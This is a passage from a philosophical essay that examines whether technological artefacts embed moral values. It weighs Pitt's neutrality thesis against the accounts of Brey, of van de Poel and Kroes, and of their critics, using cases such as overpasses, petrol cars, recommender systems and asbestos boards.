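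The problem returns with unintended system functions. Heyndels calls this category "extremely inclusive", because the water bottle on a woman's desk contributes to her health, her sports club and the global economy. If every contribution gave the bottle a value, it would have hundreds of values. Heyndels concentrates on contributions to harmful inequality, which suits the cases critics care about, but he needs to explain why only these contributions give an artefact a value.

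### Stronger and weaker forms of neutrality

Heyndels aims at a strong thesis, that artefacts *necessarily* lack moral values. One possible counterexample would be enough to refute it, even an imaginary one, so for this purpose it makes no difference whether the story about Moses is true. Some of Pitt's wording invites this reading. As Costa and Andrade report, though, Pitt ends his chapter by separating three positions:

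- Artefacts do not have values embedded in them.
- Even if we could make sense of embedded values, any artefact would have so many that the claim would say nothing significant.
- We don't know whether artefacts have values, because we don't know what values look like.

Pitt says he has mainly been defending the second claim, the charge of triviality. Heyndels leaves that charge out of his version of the argument, so refuting the strong thesis still leaves Pitt with the position he cares about most. The arguments about function and durability answer the charge better. The argument about function reduces the number of candidate values, and the argument about durability gives a reason to care about those that remain.

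Heyndels mentions another weak thesis, on which artefacts have values, but these always conflict and cancel out. He doubts that it makes sense to add and subtract values in this way. Even if it does, the thesis is hard to believe. A dike might save a town but spoil its view of the sea. The thesis requires the good and the bad to sum to exactly zero for this dike and for every other artefact.

It is much easier to believe that most artefacts have no moral value but a few do. Costa and Andrade say that mobile phones normally serve no moral goal when people talk on them, while a speed bump is meant to make traffic safer. Critics who defend only the modest claim about *some* artefacts can accept this.

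### Newer defences

Pitt returned to the subject in a short chapter, *Value-Free Technology?*. Robson and Tsou (2023) placed it next to an opposing chapter by the philosopher David Morrow in *Technology Ethics*, a collection of introductory readings. By then critics had a new example, face-recognition software that worked worse on black people than on white people. Costa and Andrade report that Pitt traced the bias to the programmers, who had trained the software with biased instructions and data. They reply that a team could make every decision without prejudice and still produce software that fails for some groups.

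Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025), in *The Ethics of Technology*, compare Pitt's chapter with Morrow's and side with Pitt. Morrow argues that technologies change what people do by making some goals easier to reach and others harder, and that the results can be good or bad whatever the users intend. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi object that this doesn't prove that technologies have *intrinsic* value, which is true, but van de Poel and Kroes, for example, don't claim that they do. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi also object that Morrow blames designers too much, whereas Pitt holds users, institutions and regulators responsible as well. This is a useful warning, but a critic of neutrality could also hold all of them responsible.

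Deborah Johnson, who distinguished four meanings of "embedded values" in 1997, now rejects talk of embedding for artificial intelligence. In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) argue that nobody can put values inside a program, because values are social and open to reinterpretation while a program is a string of ones and zeros. They argue that people attribute values to a system because of what it does in a particular setting.

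Johnson and Verdicchio use an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker, who placed a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering on a social network. Fewer women than men saw it. The network auctions each chance to show an advertisement, and companies that sell consumer products pay a lot to reach young women, so showing them the job advertisement cost more. The gender bias came from the algorithm together with the bidding and the attitudes behind it, so Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that it was not in the code.

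The experiment does show that inspecting the code alone could mislead a critic. But the auction rule was one of the causes, and the network could have kept the same advertisers and required that equal numbers of men and women see job advertisements. It seems more accurate to attribute the bias to the whole arrangement, including the code, than to say that the technology had no part in it. Johnson and Verdicchio would probably agree, since they say that artefacts have characteristics that lead people to attribute values to them. Their view therefore differs from Pitt's, although they share his doubt that anyone can find a value in the object alone.

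Johnson and Verdicchio also raise a puzzle about Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Suppose the protection of Israeli lives is embedded in it, and Hamas then finds a way to get its missiles through. The system seems to have lost this value, although nobody has changed its code. Someone who understands embedded values as tendencies under stated conditions can reply that Iron Dome may still protect people against the attacks it can handle, just as a raincoat that leaks in a hurricane may still keep out ordinary rain. Johnson and Verdicchio add that some people see the system as protection and others as a tool of domination. That is harder to answer, because those people disagree about the politics of the conflict, and stating conditions will not resolve that.

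### Does a gun change the person who holds it?

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gives a different argument against neutrality. His theory of technological mediation builds on the work of Don Ihde, who studied how technologies shape people's experience of the world. In Verbeek's view, a gun offers new possibilities for action, rather than being a passive tool for carrying out decisions its owner has already made. The person who picks it up therefore becomes a potential gunman, and the person opposite becomes a potential victim. When someone is shot, Verbeek attributes agency to the gun and the shooter together, without denying that the shooter is responsible.

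Miller sympathises but doubts that this will persuade anyone who isn't already convinced. He carried an M-16 rifle during about three years of non-combat military service, and says it felt "like carrying a heavy broomstick". Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, remembered feeling like a superhero and knowing that he would pull the trigger sooner or later. Miller asks whose experience should count, and how people who know guns only from films could judge.

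His doubt applies to claims about how a gun feels. Verbeek's point about possibilities doesn't depend on feelings, because Miller could have shot someone with the rifle and not with a broomstick. But the gun can make shooting possible without having a value. If the agency lies in the person and the gun together, Verbeek has given a reason to stop calling the gun a mere instrument, but he still needs an argument that the gun itself is good or bad.

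*Beyond the means?* (2025), a thesis from Radboud University, criticises the theory from the opposite side. Ihde and Verbeek study particular technologies, whereas the philosopher Martin Heidegger looked for the essence of modern technology as a whole. The thesis argues that their approach undermines their moral aims and leaves them closer than they think to the view that technology is a neutral instrument.

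### What hangs on the dispute

Pitt fears that belief in embedded values lets people escape responsibility. Miller replies that belief in neutrality does too, since arms companies can say they merely supply neutral tools. Costa and Andrade add that no court would acquit a man who said his machine gun made him shoot. Miller also argues that artefacts can make people do things, as when a wall around a luxury housing complex forces poorer neighbours to walk around it.

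The Nazi death camps, which the philosopher Eric Katz described in 2005, are the hardest case for neutrality. Ordinary crematoria keep each person's ashes separate and include some decoration for the mourners. The camp furnaces did neither, and they had extra chambers so that the staff could burn bodies faster. The designers of the gas chambers aimed for efficient killing and secrecy. Katz concludes that the design itself was evil, even before the guards began to use the buildings. Miller's principle gives the same result, because it is hard to think of any other reasonable justification for this combination of features.

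Miller draws three practical consequences from Katz's analysis. The first concerns excuses. At Nuremberg, Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as having dealt only with technical matters. The second concerns questions that engineers never ask. Speer later admitted that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks, and he thought technology's apparent neutrality had freed them from scruples.

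Pitt's theory does not excuse Speer, because Pitt holds people responsible for what they do, and that includes designing a building or running an armaments ministry. The danger is a careless version of neutrality in which only the final user counts as acting. Engineers who believe that version may well leave moral questions to their customers, whatever Pitt intended.

Miller draws a third, more ambitious consequence from an imagined case in which most people have turned into flesh-eating zombies and the survivors are considering death camps for them. He argues that if technology is neutral, the survivors may build the camps and worry only about their use, whereas if Katz is right, the camps are inherently evil and nobody should build them even in this case. A neutralist could answer that engineers should refuse to build death camps because they can foresee the murders. Miller finds this reason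 too weak, since a neutral camp must have good uses as well as bad ones, and the engineers would have to weigh the two.

Calling a camp neutral in Pitt's sense means that good and evil lie in its uses, not that the camp has some of each. A neutralist still has ample reason to refuse to build one if every likely use is murder. An embedded disvalue does not by itself always forbid building something, since that would require a further moral argument that no emergency could outweigh it. Whether or not artefacts have values, an engineer who receives an order for furnaces like those Katz describes must ask what they are for. Pitt's rule against blaming the machine makes this question more pressing, because the engineer can't use the machine as an excuse.

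## Is an embedded value a tendency that shows up across an artefact's normal uses?

Brey looks for embedded values in what regularly happens when people use an artefact, whereas Pitt searched the blueprint of an overpass for them and found only numbers. Researchers can check much of Brey's account because they can find out whether a car pollutes or a program leaks data without deciding where in the car or program a value might be.

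Brey argues that an artefact can have built-in consequences if some effect recurs across a wide range of its uses, even if that effect does not occur in every use. He is responding to a version of the neutrality thesis on which no consequence belongs to the artefact itself. The hammer seems to confirm that thesis because it has so many uses.

His example is an ordinary petrol car. People drive cars to work, for pleasure, as taxis, in races and to carry out contract killings. They can also exhibit a car in a museum, shelter in it from the rain or block a street with it. No single effect follows from every one of these uses. But whenever someone drives the car, it burns petrol, emits greenhouse gases and other pollutants, makes noise and moves at least one person at high speed.

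Brey calls driving a central use of a car. Central uses are accepted and frequent, and they explain why manufacturers keep making an artefact and people keep using it. Sheltering from the rain is a peripheral use, since people can do it only because manufacturers make cars for driving. Brey counts a consequence as built in if it occurs in all the central uses, so burning petrol can be built into a car even if a museum car burns none.

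Brey considers a petrol car fitted with a "greenbox", a device that captures carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide and converts them into bio-oil. Such a car can be in central use without releasing greenhouse gases. If "built in" meant "unavoidable", the greenbox would be a counterexample to the claim that emissions are built into petrol cars. Brey therefore treats built-in consequences as strong tendencies rather than necessary effects. They normally occur unless the context is highly unusual or someone takes extraordinary steps to prevent them.

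Brey (2018), in *The Strategic Role of Technology in a Good Society*, defends the same middle position against technological determinism, the view that technologies reliably cause certain social consequences regardless of context or use. He uses Latour's example of an old-fashioned hotel key with a heavy ball attached to discourage guests from walking off with it. A guest with a servant to carry things might take the key anyway, but few guests have servants, so the weight usually works.

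### From a consequence to a value

For Brey, an embedded value is a built-in consequence that helps or harms the realisation of a value. Suppose a free photo editor contains spyware that sends users' personal data to a third party every time they crop a holiday picture or make a birthday card. Harm to privacy is then one of the program's embedded disvalues, even though nobody uses it in order to lose their privacy. To be embedded, the harm has to accompany the program's central uses, but it does not have to be their purpose.

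In the 2018 article, Brey connects consequences to values through each value's satisfaction conditions, which must hold for the value to be realised. For informational privacy, the condition is that people control who has access to information about them. Spyware takes that control away, so its effect is itself a failure of the condition. Other effects are only correlated with such a failure. The injustice of the low overpass, for example, depends on who travels by bus. A critic of the overpass therefore needs evidence about how people travel, whereas a critic of the spyware can rely mostly on a record of the data it sends.

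This would not persuade Pitt. He never denied that cars burn petrol, and he could likewise grant that the photo editor tends to harm privacy while refusing to call that tendency a value or a disvalue. Brey would have to reply that "embedded disvalue" is his name for exactly this kind of tendency, so their dispute is partly about words. But Pitt also wanted talk of embedded values to make a tangible difference, and on Brey's definition it does, because a programmer can tell the spyware from a clean photo editor.

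### Which artefacts have built-in consequences?

Brey thinks some artefacts have embedded values to a greater extent than others. In his view, embedded values are more likely the more an artefact can exert force or behave on its own, and the more fixed its context of use is.

A hammer has no effect until somebody uses it, and people use hammers in many places for many reasons. A road does not act either, but Brey points out that infrastructure constrains people just by being there. A motorway through a town separates neighbours who have never driven on it. Because it stays in one place, among people whose habits change slowly, its physical effects also produce fairly stable social effects. An automatic email filter acts without its owner's involvement, sorting and deleting messages even when its owner is asleep.

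| Artefact | Does it act by itself? | How fixed is its context? | Built-in consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | Hardly at all | Few |
| Road | No, but its presence constrains movement | Very | Many, including social ones |
| Email filter | Yes | Fairly; it always handles somebody's messages | Many |
| Laptop | Yes, to a large extent | Hardly at all | Physical ones, such as using electricity, but few social ones |

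Brey mentions the laptop alongside the hammer as an artefact that seems to support neutrality, although a laptop is an electrical device that can do a great deal by itself. It lacks a fixed context of use. A thumbscrew, by contrast, is a hand tool that does nothing by itself but has only one use. An artefact can therefore score low on one factor and still have clear built-in consequences, so the factors are better as a guide to where critics should look than as a test.

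They also suggest that the hammer is a poor model for technology in general. Brey (2018) argues that neutrality is plausible only for simple, versatile tools. Most products of engineering are specialised machines, and people can do little with a microwave oven except heat food. This is a fair point about microwaves, but general-purpose computers have become more common. For a laptop or a phone, it usually makes more sense to ask about the values of a particular program than about those of the machine.

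### Where the values come from

Brey's definition concerns what an artefact tends to bring about and leaves open how it came to have that tendency. For this he turns to Friedman and Nissenbaum's work on biased computer systems, which distinguishes three origins of bias:

- *Pre-existing bias* comes from attitudes that people held before anyone designed the system. It may come from an individual designer or from the wider culture, as when gender bias in society leads companies to develop computer games that appeal more to boys than to girls.
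- *Technical bias* comes from technical limits or simplifications, such as the small screen of the organ-donor database.
- *Emergent bias* arises when people use a system in a social setting that its designers did not have in mind. A bank might install a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read.

Brey extends this classification from bias to values in general. For example, if the available programming techniques don't allow adequate security, a system may systematically breach its users' privacy. That harm has a technical origin, but it is not a bias, since it may affect everyone equally.

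The classification explains why Brey concludes that embedded values need not be the designers' values. The designers of the cash machine, for instance, may never have thought about literacy. Brey adds that designers can build in a value deliberately, but only if they understand how values get into artefacts and can foresee well enough who will use the artefact and where.

Emergent bias is hard to call "built-in", because nobody altered the cash machine when the bank moved it. Brey could say that the machine always tended to exclude people who can't read, but that the old neighbourhood had hardly any such people to exclude. Or he could say, as he does of the overpass, that an artefact *acquires* a more specific consequence from its surroundings. Either way, the machine's tendency depends on its written instructions, which somebody designed.

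### Who decides which uses are central?

Brey's account depends on the distinction between central and peripheral uses, so it matters who decides which uses are central. Researchers can measure how frequent a use is and investigate what keeps a product on the market. The remaining condition, that a central use is "accepted", is harder to apply because Brey does not say who has to accept it. If he means that society approves of the use, then a thumbscrew has no central uses today and cannot have an embedded disvalue, no matter how many people it has hurt. A better reading of "accepted" would be "established among the people who use the artefact".

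Brey's list of car uses raises a further difficulty because it includes contract killings among the central uses, although they are neither frequent nor accepted and car production does not depend on them. The list makes sense only if the central use is driving, and driving to a killing is one instance of it. Brey does say that a car's central uses draw on its capacity for driving. The 2018 article has a similar condition, that people use a product "to benefit from its highly specialized functionality".

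The consequences we attribute to a use depend on how broadly we describe it. If we describe the killer's trip as driving, it burns petrol like any other journey. If we describe it as driving to a murder, it also leads to a death. A critic could exploit this by choosing whichever description supports the verdict they want. To prevent this, we should count a consequence as built in only if it follows from what the central uses have in common, as burning petrol does and the murder does not.

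Another question is who has the authority to decide which uses are central. In his analysis of what it means for a technology to be functional, Radder (2009) counts policy makers, financiers, designers, manufacturers and users among the relevant people. His notion of function does not presuppose a principled line between "proper" functions, which designers intend, and "improper" ones, which other people intend. If there is no such line, a manufacturer can't decide which uses are central just by listing them in the manual.

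Brey's best reply is that nobody has to decide which uses are normal, because it is a matter of fact which uses are frequent and which keep the product in production. A manufacturer can get these facts wrong, for example by believing that it sells a messaging app to families when most of its customers are small businesses. The facts can also differ from place to place. A machete may be a farm tool in one country and a weapon in a civil war next door, so a claim about its embedded values has to name the country. Accounts that rely on the actions an artefact makes possible also need some notion of normal circumstances, so the problem is not unique to Brey's account.

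### Does a harm in 60 per cent of central uses count?

Suppose a photo-sharing app reveals its users' locations to strangers in 60 per cent of its central uses. Brey writes that an artefact has an embedded value when it promotes or harms that value "in all of its central uses", which seems to exclude the app. But he also writes of "strong tendencies", which do not have to produce their result every time. The two statements are compatible if the tendency must be present in all the central uses, even when the result does not occur.

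On this reading, it matters how the 60 per cent comes about. The app might reveal the location of every photo posted publicly, which is 60 per cent of all photos, but of none sent in private messages. The tendency would then be missing from one of the app's central uses, and it would be accurate to say only that posting photos publicly with this app harms privacy. Brey can accept this, because he says that built-in consequences are always relative to a set of typical uses and contexts.

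A fault in the app might instead reveal the location of six photos in ten at random, however people share them. The tendency is then present in every central use, but by Brey's wording it probably isn't strong enough. He expects the result to occur unless the context is highly unusual or someone takes extraordinary steps, and here the app doesn't reveal the location of four photos in ten, even in ordinary conditions without any precautions.

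That verdict is hard to accept, and the problem is clearer with a rarer harm. If a car's brakes fail on one journey in a thousand, failure is not what normally happens. But someone who drives to work and back every day would face a brake failure about once every sixteen months, and no engineer would say that the car had safety built in.

The account therefore needs a repair. Brey could ask how much likelier the artefact makes the harm than a reasonable alternative would, and how serious the harm is, rather than requiring it to occur normally. One brake failure in a thousand is so damning because other cars' brakes hardly ever fail. The repair fits his view that values are usually realised only to a degree, since an artefact could then also embed a value to a degree. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the alternative for comparison, and a manufacturer and its critics may choose different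 ones.

### What if people mostly misuse the artefact?

In his inaugural lecture, *Technology and Everything of Value*, Brey (2008) distinguished three ways technology contributes to social problems. It can have harmful side effects, as combustion engines do. People can misuse it on a large scale, as in Brey's example of widespread recreational use of Viagra. They can also use it correctly but too much, as with internet addiction.

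Suppose recreational users bought most of the Viagra sold, and the manufacturer would stop making it without them. Recreational use would then be frequent, established among users and the reason production continued. By Brey's criteria, it would be a central use even if every packet warned against it. Heyndels's treatment of dynamite leads to a similar result.

"Misuse" can mean use against the instructions or morally wrong use, and neither kind should be peripheral by definition. If it were, a company could rid its product of any embedded disvalue by forbidding the harmful use in the manual and still selling to the same customers. Counting misuse may seem unfair to the manufacturer, but that objection is about blame, which is a separate matter. Brey says in the lecture that often neither the technology nor its developers are to blame for such problems, yet the problems can "keep on cropping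 up simply because the technology exists".

Rare misuse is a more serious difficulty for the account. Murder is a peripheral use of kitchen knives, so it does not give them an embedded disvalue, which seems right. But a manufacturer might have good reason to sell knives with rounded tips if they cut vegetables equally well and make stabbings less deadly. Brey's definition was not meant to cover everything designers ought to consider, and someone who treated it as a complete checklist would overlook the case for rounded tips.

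### Does every car embed a great many values?

By Brey's definition, a petrol car has many embedded values and disvalues. Its exhaust harms sustainability and health, its noise harms peace and quiet, and its speed serves freedom of movement but endangers pedestrians. This looks like the surplus of values that led Pitt to call the idea trivial.

Pitt's surplus of values, however, came from counting the motives of makers and users. On Brey's account, an engineer's love of speed or a collector's pride adds nothing to the list unless it changes what the car tends to do. A long list can also be informative. An electric car endangers pedestrians, as a petrol car does, but it has no exhaust, so their lists differ in a way that matters to anyone choosing between them.

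Some of an artefact's uses also count for more than others. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in an article for the education conference OEB, calls swords and ploughshares "double-charged", meaning each can serve good and evil but leans towards one of them. A sword can save an innocent life, but people make swords to harm and kill, so they lean towards evil. In a 1997 article, Deborah Johnson described opposing tendencies in the internet. According to Brey, she thought the network's lack of hierarchy favoured democracy, but that filtering systems could give a small group control of information, and that future use and development would determine which tendency prevailed.

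Designers sometimes need the long list. Brey describes a project in which Friedman, Kahn and their colleagues designed an artificial window for interior offices, a large screen showing live pictures of nature from an outdoor camera. In laboratory tests the screen benefited office workers, as the team had hoped. But the camera also filmed passers-by without their knowledge, and many of them felt that it violated their privacy. The same use of the system helped one value and harmed another, and the team concluded that it had to solve the privacy problem before anyone developed the system further.

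Critics still have to choose which values to examine, though their choice doesn't change which tendencies the artefact has. Brey proposes concentrating on widely accepted public values, such as justice, autonomy, privacy and democracy. Lucas Introna, who studies the ethics of information systems, objects to fixing the list in advance and would rather uncover whatever interests and politics are hidden in a system. Introna's approach is more likely to turn up something unexpected, while Brey's is more likely to produce findings that legislators will act on.

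It is harder to say where the list stops. Suppose a government taxes petrol and spends the money on hospitals. Every journey in a petrol car then reliably helps to pay for medical care, but it would be silly to say that the car has care for the sick built into it. Brey's remarks on the hotel key suggest the beginnings of an answer. Brey attributes the constraint to the heavy weight rather than the whole context because the weight is the immediate cause of guests leaving the key behind. The car, however, is not the immediate cause of the hospitals' income.

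But immediacy is too strict a requirement, because exhaust gases damage the climate only over decades and together with the gases from millions of other cars. A more relevant difference may be that parliament could abolish the tax tomorrow, whereas the exhaust would warm the planet under any tax law. This difference does not separate all cases clearly, because the overpass keeps black residents from the island only as long as few of them own cars, and that could change as well. A critic who uses Brey's definition should therefore say which social facts each tendency depends on, so that others can judge how much of the result to attribute to the artefact.

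## Does the designer's intention have to be part of it?

By Brey's definition, it makes no difference that engineers don't design petrol cars to warm the planet, because the exhaust warms it anyway. Van de Poel and Kroes give designers' intentions a much larger role in their chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's collection. They propose that an artefact embodies a value if its designed properties can achieve or contribute to that value in appropriate circumstances, and can do so because people designed it for that value. A car's pollution does not fit this definition because it results from the design but was never the aim.

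The definition has two conditions. The designers must have made the artefact to serve the value, and the artefact must be able to serve it because of their efforts. Suppose the engineers of a chemical plant try to make it safe by installing an alarm, but the alarm is too quiet for anyone to hear. The plant is safe anyway, because the purchasing department happened to buy a cheap type of pipe that never leaks. The engineers designed the plant for safety and it is safe, but it doesn't embody safety, because their efforts aren't what made it safe.

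To design something for a value, people must at least try to give it the capacity to serve that value. Van de Poel and Kroes add that designers may go further, for instance by trying to prevent uses that would destroy the value. They admit that requiring this intention can look suspicious, as if designers could put a value into an artefact just by trying. But the artefact must also be able to serve the value, so trying is not enough.

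The phrase "in appropriate circumstances" allows an artefact to embody a value without always producing it. Van de Poel and Kroes adapt the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's distinction between the features that generate a value and the wider conditions that help or hinder them, sometimes preventing the value altogether. The shape of a speed bump, together with its purpose, generates the value of traffic safety. If someone puts the same bump on a racing track to test drivers' skill, the drivers should take it as fast as possible, and it no longer makes anyone safer. Van de Poel and Kroes would say that only the bump's surroundings have changed, not its designed features.

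An artefact can embody a value that isn't its function. A sea dike is for protecting people from floods, whereas a chemical plant is for making chemicals, but the plant can still embody safety if its engineers designed it to make accidents unlikely. However, an artefact doesn't embody a value just because it is useful for something good. A museum can use a hygrometer, which measures humidity, to protect its paintings, but an ordinary hygrometer does not embody the protection of art, because nobody designed it for that.

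Van de Poel and Kroes call their conditions sufficient and leave open whether they are also necessary, so an artefact that fails them may still embody a value for some other reason. In later work, van de Poel treats both conditions as necessary, and most of the criticism concerns that stronger version.

### Intended, embodied and realised value

The definition lets van de Poel and Kroes distinguish three values that people easily confuse. The intended value is the one the designers hope to serve. The embodied value is the one the artefact can serve because of its design. The realised value is the one that comes about in use.

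A speed bump outside a school can illustrate the difference between intended, embodied and realised values. Its designers intend it to make the street safer. If it is high enough to slow cars down, it also embodies safety. But if young drivers enjoy the jolt and come to the street to speed over it, the realised value may be the opposite of what the designers intended.

The distinction helps people decide what needs fixing. If the bump is well made and drivers abuse it, the council might install a speed camera and leave the bump alone. If the bump is so low that nobody notices it, the council has to rebuild it. If it works on cars but throws cyclists off their bicycles, the designers have to add cyclists' safety to their aims.

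Researchers still use the distinction. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of conference papers, reports a significant gap between the intended, embodied and realised values of AI systems. In one of its examples, designers make software explain its decisions so that people can judge when to trust it, but the explanations can instead give people an unjustified belief that it is trustworthy.

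Van de Poel concentrates on embodied value for a philosophical reason. He and Kroes hold that if something is valuable, people have reasons to respond to it favourably, but that people can also have such reasons when it is not valuable. Suppose a man promises to give his neighbour an old lamp tomorrow. He has a reason to protect the lamp from thieves, but that reason comes from his promise and would be just as strong if the lamp were ugly and broken. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reasons problem. A reason to favour an object shows that it is valuable only if the reason comes from the object itself.

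Van de Poel argues that intended and realised values both run into this problem. If engineers design a pacemaker to save lives and it doesn't work, people have a reason to admire the engineers' intentions but not the pacemaker. If a self-driving car kills several people in one accident, the cause may be a freak event or a passenger's misuse, so the deaths don't show that the car is unsafe. Relying on realised values is also impractical because nobody can observe them until the artefact is in use, and a regulator would rather know whether a car is safe before it reaches the road.

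Embodied value is supposed to avoid the problem, but it also depends partly on designers' intentions. Tollon (2021) objects in *Artifacts and affordances* that if these intentions are what really matter, the values seem to be in the designers' heads and not in the technology. Pitt would agree, since he locates Moses's aims in Moses's mind.

Van de Poel and Kroes discuss Winner's version of the overpass story, in which Moses built the overpasses low for racist reasons. They accept that people have reason to condemn his intentions, but they think people also have reason to condemn the overpasses themselves, provided the overpasses can actually keep buses off the road. If Moses had miscalculated and every bus fitted underneath, people would have reason to condemn only his intentions. So on Van de Poel and Kroes's account, a designer's intentions are not enough to embed a value in a technology,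 but the example does not show that they are necessary.

A different example suggests that the designer's intention may not have to be part of it. Suppose a quarry company leaves a long heap of rubble between a village and the sea, and the heap happens to keep out floods as well as the next village's dike does. The villagers have as much reason to protect and repair the heap as their neighbours have to look after the dike, so the purpose of the dike's designers seems to add nothing to the neighbours' reasons.

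Van de Poel and Kroes could reply that the heap, though useful, is a by-product and not a technical artefact, so it is not an example of a value in technology. But then intention only helps to decide whether the safety belongs to an *artefact*. It doesn't explain why the villagers should care about the heap, or why their neighbours should care about the dike.

### Four test cases

Van de Poel tests the definition on four cases. Three of them, the dike, the pacemaker and the knife, come from his work with Kroes, though he asks whether knives embody killing, where he and Kroes had asked about health. He later added the fourth, a recommender system, which is software that chooses which videos, articles or products to show each user.

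| Artefact | Value or disvalue | Did people design it for this? | Can it bring this about? | Does it embody it, by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea dike | Safety from floods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bread knife | Killing | No | Yes | No |
| Badly made pacemaker | Human well-being | Yes | No | No |
| Recommender system that isolates its users from other views | Untruth and lack of respect | No | Yes | No |

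The dike is the clearest case of a successfully embedded value. Van de Poel and Kroes point out that engineers and legislators base the technical and legal requirements for dikes on safety, so safety is part of what a dike is for. Good intentions are not enough, as the pacemaker shows. The knife shows why an account also needs a way to exclude misuse, since people can kill with almost anything heavy or sharp.

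The recommender system is the hard case. Its designers only want to help customers find things they like. But suppose it regularly puts users in filter bubbles, where they see little that challenges their opinions, or in echo chambers, where they hear mostly from people who agree with them. Whether real systems do this is an empirical question. Because the designers did not intend this effect, the definition implies that the system embodies no disvalue, just like the bread knife.

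However, a murderer uses the knife in a way its designers never meant, while users of the recommender system do just what its designers expect when they watch the next video. The harm comes from the way the system works, and it happens repeatedly. If anything can have a disvalue built in, this system seems a better candidate than the knife.

Van de Poel sees the difficulty and considers dropping the reference to intentions. He decides against this because the knife would then embody killing, and artefacts in general would embody far too many values, one for every possible misuse.

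But a third option is to consider how designers intend people to *use* an artefact, without requiring that they also intend the resulting value or disvalue. The knife would not embody killing, because killing is not a use its designers had in mind. The recommender system would embody the disvalue, because the harm occurs when people use the system as its designers planned. Brey's distinction between central and peripheral uses gives a similar result without mentioning designers. So the need to exclude misuse doesn't justify requiring an intention to cause harm.

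### Do designers owe a redesign?

Van de Poel's own solution relies on the fact that designers usually keep working on a product after its release. If an unplanned effect turns out to be good, they can adopt it as a purpose. Suppose the makers of an office messaging app learn that people use it to check on elderly neighbours, and they add a daily reminder to do so. The new version may then embody care for the elderly, although the original did not.

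Van de Poel argues that if the unplanned effect is bad and keeps occurring, the designers, and also the users, eventually become obliged to redesign the artefact. He borrows Winner's remark that unintended consequences are usually "not *not* intended", meaning that nobody aimed at them but nobody tried to prevent them either. Eventually the designers must aim at the opposite value, not merely avoid aiming at the harm. Until they do, van de Poel prefers to say that the recommender system *fails to embody* a good value, such as respect for truth, rather than that it embodies a bad one.

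The obligation begins at different times depending on why the designers didn't prevent the harm. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences. Designers may have been careless, they may have lacked knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had, or the outcome may have depended on events and choices still to come. Careless designers should have built the recommender system differently from the start. Designers who could not have known about the harm can owe a redesign only once evidence of it appears. If the outcome depends on what users and other companies do later, the designers have a reason to keep watching the system after its release. Van de Poel admits that these causes can be hard to tell apart, even after the harm has occurred.

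This account is sensible about what designers owe to other people but much less convincing about what the artefact is like. Builders once put asbestos boards into many buildings to protect them from fire. The boards resisted fire, so by the definition they embody fire safety. They can also release fibres that cause fatal lung disease, which their designers did not intend. On van de Poel's view, we should say that the boards fail to embody health.

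A harmless wooden chair also fails to embody protection from lung disease, so "fails to embody a good value" does not distinguish harmful artefacts from harmless ones. Van de Poel could answer that somebody has an obligation to redesign the boards but not the chair. That is true, but the obligation exists because the boards tend to make people ill, so a description of the boards cannot replace that tendency with the obligation.

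The boards are also just as dangerous if the company that made them closed decades ago and no designers are left to have an obligation. They were just as dangerous before doctors understood the disease, when the manufacturers may not yet have had one. The medical evidence changed only how much blame the manufacturers deserved for continuing to sell the boards.

### Klenk's objections and the replies

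The philosopher Michael Klenk calls van de Poel and Kroes's view the "intentional history account" because, in their view, an artefact's value depends partly on what its designers intended. Tollon agrees with Klenk's criticisms of this account and restates them. Some are about what values are like on this account, and others are about how anyone could discover them.

Klenk first objects that the account fixes an artefact's value at its creation. Nobody can later change what the designers intended, so on this account an artefact can lose its embodied value, for example by breaking, but can never acquire a different one. Yet people often repurpose artefacts. Klenk mentions portable cassette players, which people have used to listen to religious sermons, and low-rider cars, which owners rebuild so that they almost touch the ground. He also finds it odd that a dike would still embody safety in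 a world without people. He compares the fixed value to original sin, since the artefact is good or bad from its creation, regardless of what happens afterwards.

Tollon puts the point even more strongly, but goes too far, in writing that use seems to have no bearing on value in van de Poel and Kroes's account. They require that an artefact be able to serve the value when people use it, and they tell designers to anticipate how people will really behave and to check the results.

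A better reply relies on use plans. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who developed the idea, hold that designers always design a way of using an object as well as the object itself. Users can design too. Vermaas and Houkes distinguish three kinds of user:

- A passive user follows the designers' plan, like a commuter who plays music on a cassette player.
- An idiosyncratic user departs from the plan privately, like someone who props a door open with the cassette player.
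- An innovative user works out a new plan and passes it on, like a preacher who records sermons and explains to a congregation how to listen to them on the way to work.

Van de Poel counts innovative use as a form of redesign, even if nobody alters the object. The preacher has designed a new use plan, so the player together with that plan can embody a religious value that the manufacturer never considered. Odd private uses, like the doorstop, don't add an embodied value. This reply answers much of the objection, and it also explains why one person's misuse of a knife doesn't change the values the knife embodies.

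However, Van de Poel does not say how many people must adopt a new plan before it counts. If a gang teaches its members to sharpen screwdrivers into weapons, it has passed on a new plan, but few people would conclude that screwdrivers in general now embody violence. Also, if an artefact is an object together with its use plan, the preacher may have created a second artefact without changing the first.

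Klenk's next objection is that people can't tell what a designer intended by examining an object. The designer of a chair with wooden arms may have chosen wood because it was cheap, local or smooth to the touch, or because another material was a health hazard. Wooden arms are consistent with all of these intentions. If embodied values depend on intentions, people will often be unable to find out which values an artefact embodies. That is a serious drawback in an account that is supposed to guide engineers.

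Engineers write design briefs and lists of requirements partly to tell one another what a product is for, and Klenk accepts that these documents often reveal intentions fairly reliably. But they don't always survive, companies don't always show them to outsiders, and a company that expects criticism can keep its real aims out of them. If a bench manufacturer writes "armrests for comfort" in every brief, a critic who suspects that the armrests are meant to keep people from lying down may never be able to prove it.

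Van de Poel and Kroes suggest another method, which is to find out what happens when people use the artefact properly, according to its use plan. An investigator can usually read the plan in a manual or an advertisement without knowing the designers' private thoughts. Van de Poel and Kroes admit that proper use can lead to different results in different places, and that designers can make an artefact look good by defining proper use unrealistically. For example, an app might protect its users' privacy only if they change twelve settings every time they open it. They say such success would hardly matter, because value sensitive design aims to realise values in practice.

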